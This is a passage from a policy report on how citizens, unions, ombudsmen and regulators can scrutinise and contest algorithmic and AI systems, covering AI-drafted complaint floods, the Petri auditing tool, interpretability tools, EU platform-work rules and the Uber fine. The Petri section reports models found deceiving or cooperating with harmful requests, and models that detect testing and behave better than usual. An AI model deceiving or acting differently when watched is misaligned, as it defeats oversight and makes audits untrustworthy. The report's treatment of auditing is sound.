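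In Britain, ombudsmen, courts and public authorities have welcomed some of the letters and struggled with others. Marc Harris, chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (2026) that AI helps some people overcome language or literacy barriers. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be largely AI-written. Some cited laws that don't exist, and staff had to spend time checking them. In the most extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

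Freedom-of-information requests to the British government have reached record highs, according to *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates such requests, tells authorities in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that they can't reject a request just because AI wrote it or because it misquotes the law, but may refuse one that is excessively burdensome or part of a mass campaign. The guidance also says that freedom-of-information law covers the prompts officials write when they use AI at work, as well as the output. A claimant could therefore ask what instructions an official had given a chatbot about cases like hers.

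Courts are also busier. In the first half of 2026, the Administrative Court in London received 2,630 applications for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that the judge in charge suspects people without lawyers are using AI, but they caution that caseloads rise for many reasons.

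*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in submissions to government services, across 11 countries, that officials or other credible sources attribute at least partly to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. A few of the letters they received were over 4,000 pages long. In nearly all the surges, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own.

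Governments responded with AI tools of their own in 21 cases, and in 14 they made submissions harder. Australia, for example, considered reintroducing fees for information requests. Fees are quick to introduce, but they fall hardest on poor people, who may have gained most from free help with drafting. If the city charged for objections, the cleaner could end up worse off than before chatbots existed. Schmitz and colleagues prefer measures such as structured forms and digital identity checks, which would let an authority limit repeated submissions without charging everyone. These take longer to build, so governments would have to start before a surge in submissions.

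### Testing a model with Petri

Drafting tools work with what a person already knows, whereas an automated auditor can find out how a system behaves. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, does this for language models. Suppose a debt charity wants to know whether a model that banks use for customer service would hide the complaints procedure from customers. An audit with Petri would go as follows:

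1. The charity writes a short instruction describing the behaviour to look for.
2. An "auditor" model invents a scenario, with a simulated customer and simulated tools such as an account database.
3. The auditor holds a long conversation with the model under test and adapts to its answers. It can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach, according to the overview *Petri*.
4. A "judge" model reads the conversation, scores it for behaviour such as deception and writes a summary.
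5. The charity reads the worst conversations and decides whether they reveal a real fault.

At the launch, Anthropic's researchers ran 111 such instructions on 14 models and found examples of deception and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says that testing an idea takes "only minutes of hands-on effort". But users need some technical skill, because Petri runs on the programming language Python and a testing framework called Inspect, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*. A charity with one programmer could use Petri, but most benefit claimants could not.

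The software is free, but users normally pay to run the three models. In a hypothetical example, 100 conversations that each used 300,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) at an average of $5 per million would cost $150. The real price depends on the models and the length of the conversations, but it could be far less than the cost of the two years of information requests behind the Rotterdam audit.

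The charity would still need to use judgement. An unrealistic scenario may prompt behaviour that no customer would see, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The judge model may also miss harms that take local knowledge to recognise, such as the insulting Thai idiom in Singapore's red-teaming exercise. And a few shocking conversations can't show how often a model misbehaves, just as a few pairs of photos couldn't measure the bias in Twitter's cropping software.

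Petri's biggest limitation for affected people is that it tests language models, while the systems that score claimants and borrowers are usually of a different kind and closed to outsiders. Even if the bank used a chatbot, the charity could test the underlying model but might not have the bank's private instructions to it. An ordinary assistant could help the driver try different inputs on the bank's scoring model if he had the "interrogation rights" that some scholars propose, but without access he would learn little from either tool.

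### Putting a model's internal activity into words

Researchers are also building tools that describe in words what happens inside a model. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher could ask whether a model was pursuing a hidden goal and get a sentence instead of a table of numbers.

Such a tool needs the model's activations, so customers who see only its answers can't use it. For a closed model, only the company and outsiders it gives deep access, such as some embedded assessors, can use the tool. Anyone with enough computing power and expertise can extract activations from a model whose weights are public, but that still excludes most people.

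A company could publish some of the answers, which would be much easier to read than a system card. But readers couldn't check them against the activations. Someone who read that a model had "no intention to deceive" would have to trust the company, the tool and the choice of question. The GPT-4 chatbot's users gave up correct answers after reading fluent explanations, so readers might trust such statements too much.

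### Would people depend on AI companies to explain AI companies?

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI's latest system card is reassuring can't easily tell whether the answer is fair, because OpenAI wrote the card, trained the assistant and can change how the assistant talks about the company. A similar concern applies to Petri, which Anthropic developed and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

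Openness reduces this dependence because outsiders can inspect Petri's code and choose a different company's model as the judge. The Rundown AI reports that another organisation, Meridian Labs, now maintains the tool. People can also ask a rival's assistant about OpenAI's system card. This guards against one company's self-interest, but not against mistakes that several models share.

The objection is weaker for most decisions that affect people directly, because the companies that make chatbots usually have no stake in whether the cleaner gets her benefits back or how much of a fare Uber keeps. The conflict of interest is worse if the operator supplies the assistant. The bank's own chatbot might explain the bus driver's refusal so pleasantly that he never checks the missed payment, much as one kind sentence reduced complaints on the e-commerce platform. He would be better off taking the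 letter to an assistant he chooses himself.

An independent assistant can still mislead the person using it. The JUSTICE report warns that chatbots' friendly, validating tone can reinforce false beliefs, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). Harris also warns that people who get bad financial advice from an unregulated AI tool probably can't rely on the ombudsman to put things right.

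However, people don't seem to treat chatbots as a complete substitute for human help. In the JUSTICE survey, those who used one were more likely than others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity. They were also more likely to be young, male and employed, so the people who most need free advice may not be getting it from AI.

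## Which institutions let the public act on what specialists find?

Even a well-drafted complaint achieves nothing unless its recipient has to act on it. Political scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, because members of the US Congress cannot personally check what every government agency does. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators inspect agencies' work for trouble, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and step in when somebody does. They argued that fire alarms take less of Congress's time and effort than patrols, and that legislators who seem idle may still be in control.

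If the theory holds for AI, residents only need somebody to notice a fault and raise an alarm that the operator must answer. They don't have to read 1,500 register entries themselves.

### When an alarm works

A legislator who isn't an expert may struggle to tell a true alarm from a false one. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, used a mathematical model to work out when this is possible. In the model, an expert proposes a change, and a legislature that understands the subject less well accepts or rejects it. An informed outsider can comment, but may lie. The legislature can still learn from the outsider if at least one of four conditions holds strongly enough:

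- The outsider has done something costly. If somebody spends $100 to raise an issue, the result must be worth at least $100 to them.
- Lying carries a penalty. In one example, the outsider receives $11 if the legislature rejects a proposal, and either $19 or $24 if it accepts, depending on what the proposal contains. A successful lie is therefore worth $8 or $13, so a $10 penalty deters the smaller lie but not the larger one.
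- The outsider and the legislature want the same result.
- Somebody is likely to check the claim.

By these standards, drivers who hand over years of pay records show that they care about the result, but not that they are right. A regulator who can inspect the company's files could check whether they are.

Unlike the legislature in the model, which can always reject the proposal, a benefit claimant cannot reject a fraud score, so an alarm about AI has to meet further conditions. Somebody must notice the fault and connect it to the system. They must be able to afford to complain and to do so without losing their income or account. The complaint must reach a body that has power over the operator and a duty to use that power or explain why it won't.

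Liam Byrne's request for the unredacted METR report met all but the last condition, since Anthropic could refuse. Lupia and McCubbins concluded that the structure of the US Congress gives ordinary legislators considerable control, while the British and Japanese systems leave most legislators relatively powerless. Their comparison is more than thirty years old, but it still shows that the same warning can have different effects depending on who receives it.

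Relying on complaints also works badly for harms that no individual can see, so somebody still has to check AI systems without waiting for a complaint. A woman rejected by a hiring tool, for example, does not know that it selects women three quarters as often as men, so she has no reason to complain.

### Eight ways to raise an alarm

The table compares eight designs. "Step" refers to the six steps from information to power.

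| Design | Step it mainly repairs | Who can trigger it | Who pays | Must the operator respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' representatives with an expert | Knowing, understanding, judging | The representatives | The platform, if it is large enough | It must consult them, but need not agree |
| Group complaint to a regulator | Acting, binding answer | Affected people or a group acting for them | Mostly the public | Yes, if the regulator orders it |
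| Group lawsuit | Binding answer | Unions and approved organisations | The claimants at first | Yes, if the court rules against it |
| Ombudsman | Acting | A resident with a complaint | The public | It must cooperate, but can usually reject the advice |
| Equality body with access to documents | Judging | The body itself | The public | It must supply the documents |
| Researchers' data access | Judging | Researchers whom a regulator approves | The researchers' funders | It must supply the data |
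| Safe harbour and flaw reports | Judging, acting | Outside testers | The testers | Only if it has promised to |
| Advisory council | Judging | The council's members | Usually the operator | It depends on the council's powers |

Most of these designs help people who already suspect a problem. Only the rules for platform workers also require operators to tell everyone affected that they use an automated system. The cleaner whose letter did not mention a fraud score would still need somebody else to discover it.

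### Workers' representatives and their experts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Platforms must tell these workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can contest important decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

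Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to assess the change. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate.

This could remove two of the obstacles that Shipt's shoppers and Uber's drivers faced. They depended on academics who were interested in their case, but a union could now hire a statistician at the platform's expense. They also had to collect months or years of records to find out what a new pay formula had done to them. Consultation happens before the change, so the expert could ask how dynamic pricing would divide expensive fares between drivers and the platform before any driver lost money.

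The platform may listen to the expert and go ahead anyway. The right to an expert belongs to the representatives of people in an employment relationship, but platforms commonly treat their drivers and couriers as self-employed. The directive tries to correct this by presuming that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

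A worker's legal status therefore affects who can examine the algorithm. *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's plans, criticizes the debate about the directive for narrowing to legal classification. Classification deserves attention, but the directive leaves much of the implementation to member states, so a government could get classification right and still write weak rules about what platforms must show the expert.

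Platforms must also give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. A worker who suspects unfair treatment needs to find others with the same experience before a representative can raise it as a pattern. An older case from Amazon's Mechanical Turk suggests why such contact is useful. People who did small tasks there could not easily share information about their clients. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how a separate tool, Turkopticon, exposed clients who treated workers badly and helped workers push for better jobs.

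Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on research by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished their consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

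Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the new law to weaken existing protections. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for implementing directives late, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

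About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, most of them in countries that missed the deadline. Even in the four countries that met it, the right to a paid expert is too new for anyone to know how often unions will use it or how hard platforms will contest the bills.

### Complaints and lawsuits on behalf of groups

Group complaints have a longer record. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €825 million for using software to suspend drivers' accounts without proper human review. The software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent exclusion. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The AP handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

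According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which governs automated decisions, and Article 13, which covers what organisations must tell people when they collect their data.

This is close to how McCubbins and Schwartz expected alarms to work. The drivers could complain about losing access to their accounts without understanding Uber's software. One complaint could be a misunderstanding, but 171 complaints suggest a pattern worth investigating. The AP could then obtain information that no driver had, and it could punish Uber.

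The response was slow, though. The AP examined what Uber did between 2018 and 2022, so a driver excluded at the start of that period had waited eight years for the decision. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against it are also unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). An administrative fine may persuade Uber and its competitors to introduce proper reviews, but the money goes to the state, and the fine doesn't reopen drivers' accounts or replace their lost earnings.

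Many excluded workers may have good reason to complain. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relied on workers' own accounts and covered workers outside the reach of EU law, so it is weak evidence of how often Uber wrongly excluded drivers in France.

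Courts can give claimants a more direct remedy. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on a case that Italian unions had brought against Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when ill or on strike. A union is well placed to bring such a case because the rule affects all its members, and a rider who complained alone might worry about losing more shifts.

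The EU's Representative Actions Directive gives consumers a similar option. It lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue a business on behalf of many people. The bus driver could hardly justify a lawsuit over a 6-point penalty in his credit score, but an association could challenge the penalty for everyone who received it. The directive covers claims against businesses, so it would not generally help the cleaner against a welfare office, but the GDPR would let her authorise a non-profit to complain to the data protection authority for her.

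Group cases can still take years. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. Simet and Bacciarelli argue that workers should not have to secure their rights "one lawsuit at a time", which is a good reason to give them a say before a platform introduces a system.

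### Ombudsmen, equality bodies and documents

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies. In the Netherlands, a city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and the city has to cooperate with investigations. A resident with no money or legal training can therefore turn to someone who can demand an answer from officials, though an ombudsman normally recommends a remedy rather than ordering one.

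Equality bodies, which help people who have suffered discrimination, can look for patterns across cases. The EU's AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, the power to obtain documents about high-risk systems. If the documents don't show whether a system has violated people's rights, these bodies can ask the responsible regulator to arrange a technical test. A woman rejected by a hiring tool could therefore benefit from a test she could not have run herself. But many of the duties to produce these documents do not apply until December 2027, so equality bodies may have little to request before then.

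Access to documents helps only if they contain the information people need. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, examined what informed outsiders could learn from a register entry about a welfare tool. Its eight participants were four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, and one person each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. They included neither the tool's developers nor anyone who depended on it for benefits.

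The tool, Avola, helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. People translated its rules from legislation into software, and legal experts check the translation. The city, unnamed in the study, lists 18 algorithmic systems in use and labels Avola high-risk. Avola's entry is more detailed than many in the Dutch audit. It covers the data, the laws, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. According to the entry, the city has assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

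The researchers interviewed the municipal staff and drew a preliminary map of the people, software and rules around Avola. The ombudsman researchers and campaigners discussed the register in a separate workshop. Six participants then worked on the map in two three-hour sessions, one for two municipal employees and one for the four outsiders. Each person annotated a large printed copy for 40 minutes, guided by 11 questions, and discussed it with others for another 40 minutes.

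The researchers merged the six maps and analysed the result with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, even if no single part has broken. An analyst first decides which losses to prevent, such as wrongly refusing benefits, then maps who controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst identifies actions that would be unsafe if omitted or mistimed and works out how these could lead to a loss.

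The participants noticed different gaps in the entry. Municipal staff explained how city politicians approve the tool based on risk assessments. The campaigners added missing complaint routes, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked when the city had done its assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software.

The ombudsman researchers contributed least to the map. One said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". They cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked, and one noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

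De Troya and colleagues used these contributions to construct four scenarios.

| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A caseworker makes the final decision | Avola uses outdated records, and the caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law" |
| Residents can complain to the city | Staff treat each complaint separately and never notice that Avola keeps making the same mistake |
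| The ombudsman can investigate | The city's assessment mentions legal tests without describing them, so the ombudsman cannot check how programmers translated the law |
| Campaigners can request documents and go to court | The documents contain no error rates, so the campaigners cannot prove their case |

All four scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers did not identify anyone who had lost benefits in these ways, and they found no evidence in the city's assessment that Avola had violated fundamental rights. But they did find weak answers in the assessment. When asked how it measured errors, the city wrote that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". One employee suggested that the city had lacked the expertise or resources for a better assessment.

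The city had not published this assessment but gave it to the researchers. The scenarios therefore draw on both an internal document and the participants' knowledge, and the study can't separate the two. It also had no comparison group. Safety engineers with the same documents might have found the same hazards without a workshop, and research had already shown that officials can trust software too much.

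The study had six people draw maps of one tool, so it illustrates a method rather than testing it. Its most useful finding for other cities is that the entry said the city had done both assessments but not what they had found, which readers could have taken as reassurance. Publishing the assessment would have revealed that nobody was measuring Avola's errors, and an ombudsman or councillor could then have asked the city to measure them.

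Collecting complaints in one place would also help. According to municipal staff, the city passes each complaint to the caseworker handling the case. That caseworker may know the file best, but is unlikely to learn that forty colleagues have received similar complaints. An ombudsman who saw all of them could recognise a fault in the tool.

### Data and protection for outside testers

Some harms produce no complaints, so researchers need data to find them. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for data that the largest online platforms and search engines don't publish. They apply through a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data, though it can ask the regulator to change the request to protect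 security or trade secrets.

Researchers must use the data to study serious risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and must make their results available for free. They could therefore investigate ranking systems, which journalists cannot reconstruct from public advertising archives. They might also find out whether a moderation filter removes more posts in one dialect than another, even if few affected users complain.

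But users cannot apply, and most journalists can apply only if they work with a research organisation. The researchers' findings do not bind the platform, so a regulator would still have to act on them. The rules also do not cover welfare offices or banks, so neither the cleaner nor the bus driver could benefit from such a study.

AI companies may close the accounts of people who test their models without privileged access, or sue them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed safe harbours, in which a developer promises not to do either to people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. They also propose standard flaw reports, which testers could send to several developers if their models might share the flaw.

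This would help someone who discovered that a model linked people from Bihar with crime, as participants did in Singapore. They could report the prompts, the answers and the likely harm in enough detail for developers to reproduce the problem, instead of hoping that a screenshot attracted attention. But a promise to tolerate testing doesn't commit a developer to respond to reports, and the developer can withdraw a voluntary policy.

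Publication deadlines can put pressure on developers. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw often report it privately to the company and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has repaired it. A similar deadline could work for AI model faults that are not too dangerous to publish.

A safe harbour would also need to cover workers who supply data for an audit, even if the platform claims to have another reason for closing their accounts.

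### Advice or a decision

Most of these institutions give people information or help them argue. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients could advise on Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the experiment after the council called for an end to it. Two stronger designs would have changed the council's role in different ways.

A right of reply would have let the council require a written answer to each objection before the pilot began. The alderman would have had to explain publicly why the experiment was proportionate. This would have cost the city little and given elected councillors something to question beforehand. The alderman could still have given a poor answer and proceeded.

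A power to halt would have stopped the pilot. German works councils, which employees elect, have something close to this power in the workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. German law also presumes that a works council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for one. Needing the council's agreement, rather than only having to consult it, gives the employer a reason to negotiate early and to explain the system in terms the council can understand.

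Works councils are harder to adapt to public services, because employees can elect a council, while the people affected by a welfare system include current claimants, future claimants and taxpayers. A council of recipients might also block a system that would treat them better than officials do. In Amsterdam, caseworkers had their own biases, so stopping the model did not make the process fair.

One compromise would be to let the recipients' council suspend a system until the elected city council had held a public vote on it. Recipients could then force a decision without making it for everyone, and councillors would learn about a system before the city was ready to use it. The suspension would need a time limit, because an indefinite delay would amount to a veto.

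### Capture, cost and representation

Institutions that raise alarms may draw more attention to the best-organised groups than to the people with the most serious problems. Hall and Miler (2008), who surveyed lobbyists about a rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency, emphasise that interest groups not only alert legislators but also help sympathetic ones intervene afterwards. A company that can supply staff, data and draft questions for months has an advantage over a charity that can only send a letter, so an alarm system may serve the industry it was meant to control.

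A biased source can still be useful. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a legislature can learn from someone with different interests if that person would be penalized for lying or if somebody can check the claim. Regulators could therefore require groups to disclose their funding and submit the data behind an accusation. They could also hear from opposing groups, since Uber and a union each have a strong incentive to find mistakes in the other's analysis.

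Cost is a harder problem. Regulators have to read weak complaints as well as strong ones, and AI now makes both easier to write. Experts, investigations and lawsuits also cost money that could pay for more caseworkers. Grouping similar complaints would reduce the burden, because one investigation of a faulty rule can replace hundreds of separate appeals. Charging the operator for an expert makes sense if the operator profits from the system and already knows how it works. If the operator is a city, though, taxpayers would pay for both sides, which is a good reason to limit paid experts to systems that can do serious harm.

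Finally, an intermediary may not represent the people it claims to speak for. Seifter argues in the UCLA Law Review that American administrative law gives too little attention to this problem. Interest groups dominate public participation in agencies' decisions, but the usual justifications for participation hold only if the groups speak for a membership, or at least disclose how and for whom they speak. A drivers' union might push for higher pay on long trips because its most active members drive to airports, while drivers who mostly make short trips lose out.

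Seifter's criticism also applies to the Dutch mapping study. De Troya and colleagues chose ombudsmen and campaigners because they help citizens and have relevant expertise, a reasonable choice for a study of what a register discloses. But the participants could only guess how a claimant would feel about Avola, and the ombudsman researchers said the maps left out the human story.

Elections and membership votes can make unions more representative, and public bodies could ask every group whom it consulted before giving its views much weight. Neither works well for people who belong to no organisation, such as a cleaner who works irregular hours and receives benefits for a few months. Ombudsmen and regulators should therefore keep accepting complaints directly from individuals, even when a recognised group represents people in their position.
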